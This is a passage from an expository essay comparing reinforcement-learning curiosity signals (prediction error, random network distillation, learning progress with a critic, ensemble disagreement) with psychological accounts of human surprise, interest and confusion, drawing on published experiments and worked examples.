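The reward could also make a good policy worse. A policy trained on the first level covered an average distance of 319 on the third without further training. After more training there with curiosity alone, it covered only 98. Pathak and colleagues explain that the agent could not get past a difficult point and could already predict everything before it, so it received almost no reward and its policy slowly deteriorated. They call this "vaguely analogous to boredom". The comparison is weak, because bored people usually look for something else to do, while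 this agent gradually lost the ability to play.

### Video models and impossible events

Psychologists study what babies know about objects by showing them pairs of scenes, one possible and one impossible. For example, a ball rolls behind a screen and comes out the other side in one scene, but never reappears in the other. If babies look longer at the impossible scene, researchers infer that it violated the babies' expectations.

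Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, adapted this method to V-JEPA, a network that learns by filling in hidden parts of videos. Like the curiosity module, V-JEPA predicts learned features, not pixels. The researchers gave it the first few frames of a short clip and measured the distance between its predicted features for the remaining frames and the actual ones, which they called "surprise". They averaged surprise over clips throughout each video and counted a pair as correct if the impossible video had the higher average.

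V-JEPA was correct for 98% of pairs in the IntPhys test set, 66% in GRASP and 62% in InfLevel-lab. Guessing would give 50% in each. Untrained networks scored near chance, so V-JEPA had learned something about how objects behave. A related model that predicted pixels did little better than the untrained networks. V-JEPA recognised many violations involving disappearing objects, but had more trouble with collisions and with solid objects passing through each other.

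The differences behind these scores were often small. In IntPhys tests of object permanence, the average error was about 0.57 for impossible videos and 0.56 for possible ones. Comparing the highest error in each video gave a larger but still small difference, 0.61 against 0.58.

Possible events could also produce sudden peaks in V-JEPA's prediction error. When an object entered the scene, the error jumped because nothing in the earlier frames showed that it was coming. Garrido and colleagues reduced these peaks in IntPhys by varying the number of frames V-JEPA was given before each prediction and keeping the smallest error. An object coming into view is unpredictable in the ordinary way, like the roll of a die, and the raw error did not distinguish it from a contradiction.

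Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) made a harder test, *IntPhys 2*, with 1,416 realistic videos, more complicated scenes and moving cameras. They grouped the videos in fours so that the same movement was possible in one setting and impossible in another. For instance, a ball can roll straight down an empty path but not through a brick. A model therefore could not succeed simply because one kind of movement was easier to predict.

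| System | Accuracy on IntPhys | Accuracy on IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.30% | 53.75% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.22% | 57.51% |
| Cosmos-4B | 85.42% | 49.41% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.40% | 53.75% |
| People | not reported | 96.44% |

Bordes and colleagues tried most of the models with about a dozen settings and reported the best result for each, which inflates the models' scores. The human score came from a majority vote among three raters per video. On a separate set of videos whose answers the researchers kept secret, people scored 92.44% and V-JEPA 2 scored 56.40%.

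Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, tested whether more childlike experience would help by training a V-JEPA model on 472 hours of video from cameras worn by three young children. It scored 50% on IntPhys 2, while three other models scored between 52% and 54%. In the pairs of videos they examined closely, the models' errors rose and fell in almost the same way whether the event was possible or impossible. Noise can easily change the averages of such similar curves, so a correct answer may not mean that a model detected the impossible event.

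These results are from 2025, and newer models may do better. A poor score also does not show that prediction error is unlike surprise. If a model has not learned that bricks are solid, a ball passing through one contradicts nothing it has learned. The model's predictions are at fault, and a person with the same mistaken beliefs would not be surprised either. The peaks in error when objects enter the scene are a stronger objection to the comparison, because the error rises without a contradiction.

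In the experiments with babies, they respond to the event by looking longer, which gives them more time to learn. V-JEPA's "surprise", by contrast, is a number that researchers calculate by comparing two lists of features. Garrido and colleagues froze the networks during testing, so nothing the models saw could change them. The error did not make V-JEPA look longer, remember the event or revise its predictions. Bordes and colleagues more cautiously call prediction error a "proxy for surprise".

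### Having an error, registering it and being rewarded for it

A prediction has an error whenever it differs from what happens. A printed weather forecast can therefore have an error, although the page does not detect it. A system registers an error if one part of it calculates the difference and another part uses the result. The system is rewarded for the error if the result also increases the reward or utility that guides its choices.

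| System | Has an error | Registers it | Is rewarded for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA during testing | yes | no | no |
| V-JEPA during training | yes | yes, to improve its predictions | no |
| Agent with the curiosity module | yes | yes, to improve its predictions and calculate a reward | yes |
| Macedo and colleagues' agent | yes | yes, to choose what to investigate | yes |

The agent described by Macedo and colleagues explores a simulated town. From a distance, it can see a building's shape but has to estimate its purpose from similar buildings in memory. For example, it might assign probabilities of 0.66 to a hotel, 0.30 to a church and 0.04 to a post office. If it arrives and finds a post office, the contrast surprise is 0.70. The agent also calculates the surprise it expects from each possible visit. When it has no other motives, it goes to the object with the highest total of actual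 and expected surprise.

This agent can also be surprised by something it did not predict. For example, it may make no prediction about a building's windows, see that they are round, then check its memory and find that most buildings have rectangular ones. This resembles the human response to a rabbit in an office. The curiosity module's forward model, by contrast, predicts every feature at every step, relevant or not.

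Surprise in people involves registering an error, since the mismatch between what they expected and what happened affects what they do next. But surprise does not require a reward. A driver whose brakes fail is surprised, but she has no reason to seek out the experience again. Designers can also reverse the reward and train an agent to avoid surprise without changing how it calculates its errors. The registered error is therefore the strongest counterpart of surprise, while a reward for error is closer to a liking for surprise.

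Only part of an agent may register a prediction error. The curiosity module uses the error to train the forward model and the policy, but does not give it to the policy as an input. When the hidden door opens, the policy receives an image of the open door but no signal that the forward model failed to predict it. In the model of human surprise, that signal reaches the whole system.

### An error at every step

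A world model produces a prediction error at every step. The human detector also runs all the time, but people are not surprised by every moment of an ordinary walk because a threshold keeps the detector's weaker signals from interrupting them. Macedo and colleagues add that if surprise is the signal itself, a very weak signal could be an unconscious surprise. Prediction error is therefore a reasonable counterpart of the detector's signal, but not of the whole interrupted state that Noordewier calls surprise.

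People also seem to check a mismatch before it affects them much. Reisenzein and colleagues describe an experiment in which unexpected changes lasted only a tenth of a second. Most participants said they had seen the changes, but their attention and response times were unaffected, perhaps because they had too little time to confirm them. The curiosity module has no such check, so an error from a single faulty image produces a reward immediately.

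The lack of a threshold also changes what the agent learns to seek. In the invented house, each step in the familiar corridor earns a reward of 0.05, and the first pull of the lever earns 1.00. Ignoring discounting, twenty steps along the corridor are worth as much to the agent as discovering the hidden door, even though twenty ordinary moments do not add up to one surprise for a person.

An engineer could easily add a threshold, such as rewarding only errors above 1.5. The agent would then get no reward for the corridor and would still get 1.00 for the first pull of the lever. But it would also still get 0.90 for the random screen, because the screen's error of 1.8 is above the threshold. And when the door first opened, the agent would still choose its next action with the same policy.

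## Novelty and learning progress as counterparts of interest

Even with a threshold on prediction error, an agent would keep watching a screen of random noise, whereas most people would soon lose interest. This may be partly because people care whether there is anything to understand, which can't be determined from the size of an error. Two other kinds of curiosity reward are closer to human interest. Novelty signals reward an agent for observations it has rarely met, and learning-progress signals reward it for experiences that improve its world model.

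### What makes people interested

In 1994 George Loewenstein proposed that people become curious when they notice a gap between what they know and what they want to know, and that this curiosity is an unpleasant feeling of deprivation. *An Integrative Appraisal Model of Epistemic Curiosity* (Erdemli, Audrin and Sander, 2025) reviews this theory and its rivals. In one brain-imaging study consistent with Loewenstein's view, blurry pictures that made people curious activated regions associated with conflict and arousal, and relieving the curiosity activated regions associated with reward.

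The difficulty is that people aren't curious about most of the many gaps in their knowledge. Erdemli and colleagues remark that if noticing a gap were enough, encyclopaedias would be addictive. Oudeyer and colleagues add that the theory does not explain why people sometimes explore in ways that increase their uncertainty, or how the size of a gap affects its appeal. *From Psychological Curiosity to Artificial Curiosity* (Sun, Qian and Miao, 2022) adopts the common refinement that a gap has to be manageable, because very large gaps discourage people and very small ones bore them.

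The psychologist Paul Silvia explained interest through appraisals, which are quick and mostly automatic judgements of what something means for the person. In his account, people become interested when they judge that a thing is new or complex and that they can come to understand it. A page of equations that is new to both a student and a child may interest only the student, who can almost follow it. This account fits the recollections that Noordewier and Gocłowska gathered, in which people felt able to cope when interested and unable to cope when confused.

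Erdemli and colleagues propose a broader list. In their model, a knowledge gap produces curiosity only if the person finds it relevant, new and attractive enough, and expects to be able to cope with the answer and its consequences. Someone may want to know whether their spouse is unfaithful if they could leave or repair the marriage, but avoid finding out if they could do neither. When a gap is relevant but the person doubts they could cope, it leads to anxiety instead of curiosity. The model combines many earlier findings, but its predictions about which gaps make people curious still need direct tests.

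The same researchers use "curiosity" for wanting an answer and "interest" for enjoying the answer after getting it. Interest has a wider meaning here, but the difference between wanting and enjoying matters for deciding when to reward an artificial agent. Silvia's two appraisals offer a simpler first comparison. By that standard, a signal that corresponds well to interest should be high for things that are new to the agent and that it can understand.

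### Random network distillation

The simplest measure of novelty is a count. An agent can reward itself with 1/√n, where n is the number of times it has visited a state, so the first visit earns 1 and the hundredth earns 0.1. Counting fails with camera images, because the same image almost never occurs twice. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, replaced the count with the error of a neural network. Random network distillation, or RND, works as follows:

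1. Designers create a target network with random weights and never change them. It turns any observation x into a list of numbers, f(x). The numbers mean nothing, but the same observation always produces the same list.
2. A second network, the predictor, receives the same observation and produces its own list, f̂(x).
3. The intrinsic reward is the squared distance between the two lists, ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖².
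4. Training adjusts the predictor to reduce this distance for the observations that the agent has collected.

In random network distillation (RND), the predictor receives an observation the agent has already made, so its error depends on how familiar that observation is, not on what happens next. An agent can therefore use RND without a world model.

The reward falls with repeated visits because neural networks make smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training data. Burda and colleagues tested this by training predictors on images of handwritten digits, mostly zeros, with varying numbers of examples of one other digit. Predictors trained on more examples of the other digit made smaller errors on new images of it. In theory, a predictor could learn to copy the target network perfectly on every input, which would end the reward even for places the agent had never seen. The digit test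 suggests that ordinary training does not generalise that far.

RND became well known through Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game whose first level has 24 rooms full of deadly obstacles. Even a perfect player goes hundreds of steps between rewards. According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards*, people average about 4,700 points, and DQN, an influential earlier algorithm, scored 0% of that. In 2016 an agent with a count-based reward found 15 rooms and averaged about 3,700 points. The largest RND experiment averaged 10,000 points over nine runs, each of which found 20 to 22 rooms. In a smaller but longer experiment, one run out of ten found all 24 rooms and scored 17,500.

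Agents that received only the novelty reward and ignored the score still found more than half the rooms, and the best run found 21. The reward often jumped at recognisable events, such as narrowly escaping an enemy or picking up a torch for the first time. It also jumped when the agent lost a life, so a high reward did not mean that anything good had happened. These scores have since been surpassed, and *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (2021) traces the progress from 6,600 points in 2016 to superhuman play by later methods.

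### The noisy television

Burda and colleagues list four reasons why a network's predictions can fail:

- it has seen too few similar examples;
- the outcome is random;
- the network lacks necessary information or is too simple for the problem;
- training has failed to find the best solution available.

Only the first of these indicates novelty, but an agent rewarded for prediction error is rewarded for all four. Random outcomes cause the noisy-television trap, in which the agent in the invented house stays in front of the screen. OpenAI compares an agent in this trap to a gambler at a slot machine. Its researchers produced the trap by putting a television with random channels in a simulated maze.

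Randomness can come from an agent's controls as well as from something like a television. When researchers test agents on Atari games, they often make the controls slightly unreliable, so the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. The games contain little chance, but unreliable controls make even walking from one room to the next unpredictable. An attraction to unpredictable things can also be mistaken for skill. In a bowling game, an agent rewarded only for prediction error played better than agents trained on the score. OpenAI's researchers think the agent was seeking the flashing scoreboard that followed each strike, because the flashes were hard to predict.

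RND's design avoids some of these problems. The target network is deterministic and the predictor has the same structure, so the predictor can in principle learn to copy the target exactly. OpenAI therefore described RND as "immune" to the noisy television.

That claim was too strong. The target network produces the same output whenever it receives the same image, but a screen of static almost never shows the same image twice. In an experiment in *Curiosity-Critic*, an agent whose RND networks received images spent nearly all its time among random ones. An otherwise similar agent whose networks received only its location did not get stuck, because a location becomes familiar whatever appears there. With enough training, the image-based predictor might have learned to copy the target on static too, but the experiment's 35,000 steps were evidently too few.

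Even when RND escapes the trap, it cannot distinguish new things that can be understood from those that cannot. Suppose the agent in the invented house has walked the familiar corridor 100 times and visited the lever and the screen once each. A count-based reward of 1/√n gives 0.1 for the corridor and 1 for each of the other two. After 100 visits to each, all three earn 0.1. The agent eventually leaves the screen, but it has given the static as much attention as it gave the lever that opens a hidden door.

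### Rewarding improvement

Two rewards that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991 mark the start of this line of work. The first was the raw prediction error. The second was the fall in error after the world model had trained on the new experience:

learning progress = error before training − error after training

Training cannot make static predictable, so this reward should disappear when the agent watches the screen, while the lever should keep producing it until the agent has mastered the lever. In practice the calculation can produce false progress, because it measures the error before and after training on the same observation. Suppose a model predicts 3.5 for a fair die, the best possible prediction, and the die shows 6, an error of 2.5. Training moves the prediction slightly towards 6, say to 3.6, so the error on that same roll falls to 2.4. The agent receives a reward of 0.1 although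 its prediction for future rolls is now slightly worse. A roll of 1 would produce the same false reward by moving the prediction down to 3.4.

*Curiosity-Critic* replaces the error after one training step with an estimate of the error that will remain when training is complete. The method adds a small network, the critic, which learns how unpredictable each situation is:

1. The world model makes a prediction, and the agent measures its error.
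2. The world model trains on the actual observation.
3. The critic trains to predict the error that remains after this update.
4. The intrinsic reward is the error from the first step minus the critic's estimate.

The critic can pool what it learns from many visits and similar places, so one lucky update affects it less than it affects Schmidhuber's second reward. Its task is also easier than the world model's, because it only has to learn that the screen is hard to predict, not what the screen will show.

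The formula comes from the more ambitious goal of rewarding the agent for reducing its errors on everything it has experienced so far. Calculating this directly would mean testing the model on its whole history after every step. But if later improvements count as much as immediate ones, the intermediate errors cancel in the sum. For example, if training lowers the error for the lever from 2.0 to 1.2, then 0.5, then 0.1, the improvements are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4. They add up to 1.9, which is the first error minus the last. The agent therefore needs only the current error and a good estimate of the final one.

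In the house, the three kinds of signal give these rewards when the agent first visits the lever and the screen:

| Place | Raw error | Novelty, 1/√n | Error minus critic's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar corridor | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Lever that opens a hidden door | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Screen of random noise | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

The last column is closest to how a person would probably rank the places, but it assumes the critic can already estimate the irreducible part of each error accurately. A new critic that estimated this part as zero everywhere would give the screen its full 1.8. The agent would have to watch static for a while to learn that there was nothing to learn from it, whereas an adult already knows this from other screens.

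### A world half full of static

The experiment in *Curiosity-Critic* used a grid of 900 cells. In one half, each cell had a fixed pattern of 200 binary pixels. In the other half, every visit produced a new random pattern. The world model received the agent's location and had to predict the pattern there. Each agent started in the random half, next to the boundary, and took 35,000 steps. The table gives averages over five runs, and the share of time is calculated from the last 5,000 steps.

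| Exploration method | Final error in the learnable half | Time in the learnable half |
|---|---|---|
| Raw prediction error | 7.11 | about 0% |
| RND on images | 6.84 | 1.3% |
| Visit count | 5.59 | 58.7% |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 | 32.2% |
| Random movement | 2.35 | 42.6% |
| RND on locations | 2.22 | 52.8% |
| Error minus learned critic | 1.86 | 70.9% |
| Error minus true irreducible error | 1.74 | 95.3% |

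The agent with the learned critic ended with the most accurate world model of any that did not know the true amount of noise in advance. Its critic came within 5% of the correct value for the random cells after 400 steps. Schmidhuber's second reward did much better than his first but worse than moving at random, which is consistent with the false progress in the die example. Random movement did unusually well here because the grid had no walls and the learnable half was next to the starting point. It would probably do much worse in a maze.

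It is hard to explain why the agent with the visit count had a final error more than twice as large as that of the agent with RND on locations, even though it spent more of its late training in the learnable half. The paper attributes the poor result to time wasted on random cells, but the figures do not support this. An agent whose critic stored its estimates in a table also reached an error of 1.91 with only 32.0% of its late steps in the learnable half. The accuracy of a world model evidently depends only partly on how much time the agent spends there.

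The experiment is also very simple. The agent's actions determined where it went, but its predictions did not take those actions into account, unlike the predictions of world models used for games or driving. The comparison did not include ensemble disagreement or learned features such as those in Pathak and colleagues' curiosity module. It remains unknown whether a critic could learn the noise level of a complicated visual world.

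Researchers also disagree about the formula for learning progress. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue that the usual version may lead to worse exploration, and they propose using the size of the change in error, whether the error rises or falls. If someone rewired the lever in the house to open a different door, the agent's error would suddenly rise. The usual formula would count this as negative progress, even though the agent would again have something to learn from the lever.

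### Do people follow learning progress?

*Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) tested 382 people in an online game with four families of cartoon monsters. On each turn, participants saw a monster and guessed which of two foods it liked. In the easiest family, one visible feature determined the answer. The second family added an irrelevant feature, and the third required participants to combine two features. The fourth family's preferences were random, so nobody could learn them. After 15 compulsory turns with each family, participants had 250 turns in which they chose the family themselves.

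The researchers told 196 participants to learn as much as possible about all four families and to expect a test. The other 186 had no learning goal. The first group spent 36.9% of its turns on the random family, which nobody could learn. An even split would have given 25%. The second group spent 23.4% of its turns there and preferred the easiest family. The participants with a learning goal may have suspected that the random family had a rule they had not yet found.

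To see what guided these choices, the researchers modelled the appeal of each family as a weighted sum of two numbers:

appeal = w₁ × recent success rate + w₂ × recent change in success rate

The first number measures how well a participant did on the last 15 guesses about that family, and the second measures learning progress over the same guesses. A model with both numbers fitted the choices better than one with either alone, and it was the best model for 71% of participants with a learning goal and 74% of those without one. This analysis left out 17 people who had not mastered any family.

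Following learning progress also seemed to keep people away from the random family. Among participants whose choices depended mainly on progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who mainly chose families they were getting wrong. This difference is what the theory predicts, but it does not prove that following progress caused the better results, because the researchers identified the two groups from the participants' own choices.

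Two further studies found that novelty matters as well. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues let people move freely between environments with learnable but noisy sequences. Participants stayed longer where they were making more progress. When they left, they tended to choose places that looked new and where they could expect to learn. In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024) found similar preferences in 102 children who played a hiding game on a touchscreen.

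### Do people get stuck at the noisy television?

People are more susceptible to random novelty than the example of the house suggests. Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, built a human version of the noisy television and analysed the behaviour of 57 participants. Each participant moved through a hidden network of 61 images by clicking one of three buttons under each image. A chain of six images led to a prize, and two other images were traps that sent people back towards the start. At the fourth image of the chain, one button led to an image chosen at random from 50 others. From any of these, two buttons led to another random image and the third always led back to the chain.

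Participants knew that there were three prizes, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, and that they had to find a prize five times. Everyone reached the same prize location in the network each time, because the chance of reaching either of the others was about one in 100 million. The value of the prize there differed between participants, so those who found 2 francs had a good reason to keep looking, while those who found 4 francs had none.

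The 2-franc group kept returning to the random images, and their searches did not become noticeably shorter over the last four rounds. The 4-franc group explored less, but some participants in it still spent time among the random images after finding the best prize. Poor memory does not explain this well, because 30 of the 57 participants could draw the whole path from the traps to the last image before the prize when the experiment ended.

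The researchers then compared simulated agents that sought novelty, surprise or information gain, which is the amount by which an observation improves the agent's model of the world. An agent that seeks information gain should eventually lose interest in the random images, as an agent with a well-trained critic would. Novelty-seeking described most participants best, and information gain came second. By the fifth round, the novelty model predicted more than 60% of individual clicks, compared with 33% by chance. *Novelty is not surprise* also found novelty to be the best explanation in an earlier task, but it suggests that people asked to draw an accurate map might seek uncertainty instead.

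These results weaken the argument that a good counterpart of interest must ignore randomness, but they do not show that people enjoy watching static. Participants chose their actions and saw meaningful new pictures, which is more like changing channels or scrolling through social media. The search for money also gave many of them a reason to look everywhere. Modirshanechi and colleagues caution that their model, which has about 30 adjustable parameters, may summarise people's choices without describing the thinking behind them.

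### The closest match

Of the signals discussed so far, learning progress measured against a critic's estimate is the closest to interest. RND captures the first of Silvia's appraisals, that something is new, but not the second, that one can come to understand it. A reward for learning progress depends on both. The agent gets no reward for a familiar corridor, which it has already learned, or for static, which it can never learn.

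The critic makes the second appraisal relative to the agent's abilities. It learns from the errors of the agent's world model, so its estimate includes both true randomness and regularities that the model is too simple to learn. It would therefore reduce the reward for a pattern beyond the world model, much as a listener who understands none of a lecture in an unfamiliar language soon stops trying, even though the lecture is not random. This is close to the psychologists' idea of coping potential, but it covers only the ability to predict, not the ability to cope with what one finds out.

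A more serious mismatch is in timing. Someone who hears a trivia question is curious until they hear the answer. An artificial agent is rewarded for learning progress only when it makes the observation it learns from, which is when a person would be enjoying the answer rather than still wanting it. *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* describes research in which people's curiosity depended partly on whether they expected to learn something by exploring further, and a proposal that people are most curious when they feel on the verge of learning. The adults in Poli and colleagues' study also seem to have chosen their next environment by the progress they expected to make there.

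A defender of the artificial signal can reply that reinforcement learning agents also estimate the value of future rewards. If the lever will yield a reward of 1.9 in three steps and the discount factor is 0.9, the agent's present estimate should be 1.9 × 0.9³, or about 1.39. This estimate leads the agent to approach the lever before it has learned anything from it, much as curiosity leads a person to seek an answer. On this reading, the reward corresponds to enjoying new knowledge and the value estimate to wanting it.

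RND experiments support the reply. Burda and colleagues gave their agents a separate value estimate for novelty. Agents that received only the novelty reward found more rooms when this estimate continued past the end of a game into the next one. They also found more with a discount factor of 0.999 than with 0.99. A novelty reward 100 steps away keeps about 90% of its value with the first factor and 37% with the second, so the agents explored better when they looked further ahead. Similarly, Oudeyer and colleagues describe dopamine neurons in monkeys that responded more strongly just before an informative cue than before an uninformative one, even though both offered the same expected reward.

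The reply works better for familiar kinds of discovery than for new ones. An agent learns its value estimates from rewards it has already received, so it can expect something behind a closed door only if similar doors have led to reward before. The estimates can also go out of date, because the reward for the lever disappears as the agent learns how the lever works. An agent with a world model could look ahead more directly by imagining the result of an action. It could apply RND or ensemble disagreement to the imagined observation, but not raw error or learning progress, which both require a real observation to compare with the prediction.

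A value estimate also does not specify what the agent wants to know. The estimate of 1.39 would be the same for a hidden door, a new sound or an odd pattern on the wallpaper if the agent expected the same reward at the same distance from each. Someone who wonders where a door leads would not be satisfied by learning about the wallpaper.

These rewards also omit relevance, the first condition in the Geneva model. The weight on the intrinsic reward, β, usually stays fixed or shrinks over time. In Modirshanechi and colleagues' experiment, people explored more when they could still hope for a better prize. To describe this behaviour, the researchers had to let the weight on novelty change with that hope. An agent with a fixed weight would get the same reward for studying the wallpaper whether it had plenty of time or needed to escape a fire.

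## Ensemble disagreement as a counterpart of confusion

Silvia's theory of interest also covers confusion. *Interest and Confusion Contrasting Theoretical Approaches* explains that people become confused if they encounter something new and complex and doubt that they can understand it.

Ensemble disagreement is probably the closest signal to confusion in a world-model agent. The agent trains several models to predict the same thing and measures how much their predictions differ. The models agree where they have learned enough, so disagreement shows where the agent's understanding is incomplete. Whether disagreement resembles confusion depends on what confusion involves beyond a lack of understanding.

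### An impasse and two ways out

Confusion lasts until the person resolves the mismatch or gives up, whereas surprise may be over in a second. Confusion also differs from ignorance. Someone who has never thought about how locks work is ignorant of them but not confused. She becomes confused when she takes one apart and the pins seem to block the key that opens it.

The blogger Neuroskeptic (2011) points out that a dictionary definition of "confused" covers both feeling unable to understand something and merely showing that one doesn't. A pupil who confidently misuses a formula is confused only in the second sense, and so does not feel the emotion of confusion.

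The psychologists Sidney D'Mello and Arthur Graesser trace confusion to an impasse, an obstacle or contradiction that stops a person's progress. *Surprised–curious–confused* (Vogl, Pekrun and colleagues, 2020) draws on this account. People who work their way past the impasse feel enjoyment or delight. If a solution seems impossible, they become frustrated, and continued failure can lead to boredom and giving up.

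A good explanation can reduce confusion. Nerantzaki, Stergiadou and Metallidou (2025), in *Affective Reactions When Learning That Our Answer Is Biased*, gave 596 Greek university students reasoning problems that people often get wrong with confidence. The students rated their emotions after learning whether they were right, and again after reading why the correct answer was correct. Surprise, curiosity and confusion all fell after the explanation, and confusion fell the most. Since the explanation always came second, some of the fall may be due to time passing.

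### Confident mistakes

Vogl and colleagues produced confusion by telling people they were wrong. Students at a German university judged 20 statements as true or false, including common misconceptions such as "Chameleons match their color to their environment". They rated their confidence in each answer, learned whether it was correct, and then rated their surprise, curiosity and confusion from 1 to 5.

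The more confident people had been in a wrong answer, the more confused they felt. The standardised coefficients were .50, .60 and .57 in the three experiments. The effect was about as strong for surprise and weaker for curiosity. But the confusion was mild. Ratings averaged between 2.1 and 2.3 after wrong answers and about 1.2 after right ones.

The researchers then measured how much people wanted to learn more. The table shows how strongly curiosity and confusion after a wrong answer predicted this. A value of .10 means that when a person's confusion was one standard deviation higher, they explored about 0.1 standard deviations more, with curiosity held constant.

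| Experiment | People | Measure of exploration | Curiosity | Confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 102 | rated wish for an explanation | .225 | .106 |
| Second | 373 | asked for an explanation or not | .171 | .034 |
| Third | 125 | pieces of information requested, 0 to 3 | .316 | .100 |
| Third and two repeats, combined | 372 | pieces of information requested, 0 to 3 | .330 | .079 |

The combined figures come from *Surprise, curiosity, and confusion promote knowledge exploration* (Vogl, Pekrun and colleagues, 2019), which repeated the third experiment with 169 people online and 78 in a laboratory. (The repeats have the earlier date because the original paper took longer to appear in a journal issue.) Confusion had a positive coefficient every time, but in the second experiment and both repeats it was too small to distinguish from chance. In the second experiment, people asked for the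 explanation after 96% of their wrong answers, so there was little variation for any emotion to predict.

Confusion thus seems to make people explore a little more, and curiosity has a much stronger effect. Vogl and colleagues suggest that the average effect of confusion may be small because people who expect to resolve their confusion explore more, while those who don't withdraw. The experiments did not test this directly, and people had little reason to withdraw when an explanation was one click away.

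The order of the emotions is also uncertain. The researchers' statistical model places surprise before confusion, which fits the theory, but participants rated both at the same moment. Within each person the two ratings rose and fell together (correlations between .68 and .75), so some participants may not have clearly distinguished the two emotions.

### How an agent measures disagreement

*Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019) took its idea from active learning, in which a program chooses the examples from which it will learn. The method works as follows:

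1. Designers create K predictors with the same structure but different random starting weights.
2. Each predictor receives the same state s and action a, and predicts the next observation or a list of features extracted from it.
3. The agent averages the K predictions, then measures how far each lies from the average.
4. The mean squared distance is the intrinsic reward.
5. The agent acts, records what actually happens, and trains all the predictors on it.

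If f_k(s, a) is the prediction of the k-th model and f̄(s, a) is the average, then

intrinsic reward = (1/K) × Σ ‖f_k(s, a) − f̄(s, a)‖²

Training makes the predictors' outputs converge wherever the agent has collected enough data. In places it has never visited, their predictions usually still differ, because the predictors started with different weights and have had no data from those places to learn from.

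Suppose the agent in the invented house has three predictors. For the lever, 0 means the hidden door stays shut, 1 means it opens halfway, and 2 means it opens fully. The door actually opens fully. For the screen, 0 means dark and 2 means bright, and each is equally likely at every moment.

| Situation | Three predictions | Disagreement | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lever, before training | 0, 1, 2 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
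| Screen, before training | 0, 1, 2 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| Lever, after training | 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Screen, after training | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Lever, if all predictors share a mistake | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 4.00 |

At first, neither the error nor the disagreement distinguishes the lever from the screen. With training, the predictors learn that the lever opens the door. They cannot learn what the screen will show next, so they converge on the average, 1, which minimises their squared error. The error at the screen never falls below 1.00, but the disagreement goes to zero, so using disagreement avoids the noisy-television problem. In practice, the agent needs enough visits for the predictors to settle, and with limited data they will agree only approximately.

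### Disagreement about imagined futures

The formula for disagreement does not use an actual observation, so an agent can apply it to actions it has only imagined. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020) used this property in Plan2Explore, an agent that builds on Dreamer.

At each step of an imagined sequence, an ensemble of models predicts the features of the next image, and the variance of their predictions is the reward for the exploration policy. The data this policy collects train both the world model and the ensemble, so the policy gets less reward for returning to the same places.

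Suppose the agent is in the corridor and uses its world model to simulate walking to the lever and pulling it three steps later. The disagreement among the predictors about the result is 0.67. With a discount factor of 0.9, the simulated pull adds 0.67 × 0.9³, or about 0.49, to the value of heading for the lever. The agent therefore has a reason to try the lever before anything surprising has happened.

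The method still relies on the world model to simulate the right situations. If the model has not been trained on anything like a lever, it may not simulate one, and the ensemble will then produce no disagreement about levers.

Ensemble disagreement is highest before the agent has the answer, so its timing fits curiosity better than the timing of learning progress does. It fits confusion less well, because confusion usually arises only after some puzzling information has arrived.

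### Three signals in one driving agent

Khanzada and Kwon compared disagreement in InDRiVE, their simulated driving agent, with two alternatives: RND and the curiosity module of Pathak and colleagues. All three versions used the same Dreamer world model, and each trained for 500,000 steps in one town without task reward. The agent saw simplified images in which colour marked the type of object. It chose among three steering angles and three throttle settings, and had no brake. The disagreement version used eight predictors.

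The researchers then froze each agent and tested it on four routes in that town and four in another it had never seen. A drive counted as a success only if the agent reached the end without colliding, crossing a lane marking, leaving the road or driving the wrong way. In a second stage, the agents practised either lane following or collision avoidance for 10,000 steps in the first town. A fourth agent trained on the task reward throughout, for 510,000 steps. The table gives average success rates over five training runs.

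| Test | Disagreement | Curiosity module | RND | Task reward only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar town, before practice | 75.7% | 62.6% | 68.6% | not tested |
| New town, before practice | 73.2% | 48.6% | 55.8% | not tested |
| New town, lane following | 93.7% | 79.6% | 95.0% | 89.0% |
| New town, collision avoidance | 94.8% | 85.0% | 88.8% | 88.4% |

Before practice, the agent trained on disagreement lost 2.5 percentage points in the new town, while the other two lost about 13 and 14. After practice, the RND agent was slightly better at lane following there. In the familiar town, the agent trained only on task reward followed lanes perfectly.

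The agent probably learned to drive without a driving reward because a crash or a crossed lane marking ended the episode and with it the chance of further reward, much as dying did for the curious agent in Super Mario Bros. This could also have favoured disagreement over the other two rewards. Disagreement was measured as a variance, which is never negative, so continuing to drive could only add to the agent's reward. According to the formulas Khanzada and Kwon give, they subtracted a running average from the other two rewards, so every step with less novelty than usual lowered the agent's total. Those agents had less reason to avoid a crash. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the scaling of the rewards and not from disagreement itself.

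The researchers also caution that they used one simulator, one pair of towns and simplified controls. If the advantage holds elsewhere, it would show that disagreement is useful for exploration, but a signal can be useful in that way without resembling confusion.

### Agreed and wrong

Vogl and colleagues' main finding, that confident mistakes confused people most, complicates the comparison because the nearest thing to confidence in an ensemble is agreement. Suppose that the agent has already pulled a hundred ordinary levers that did nothing. All three predictors may then predict that the new lever will do nothing, as in the last row of the table for the house. When the door opens, the error is 4.00, the largest in the table, but the disagreement is 0, so the agent gets no reward for the event most likely to confuse a person.

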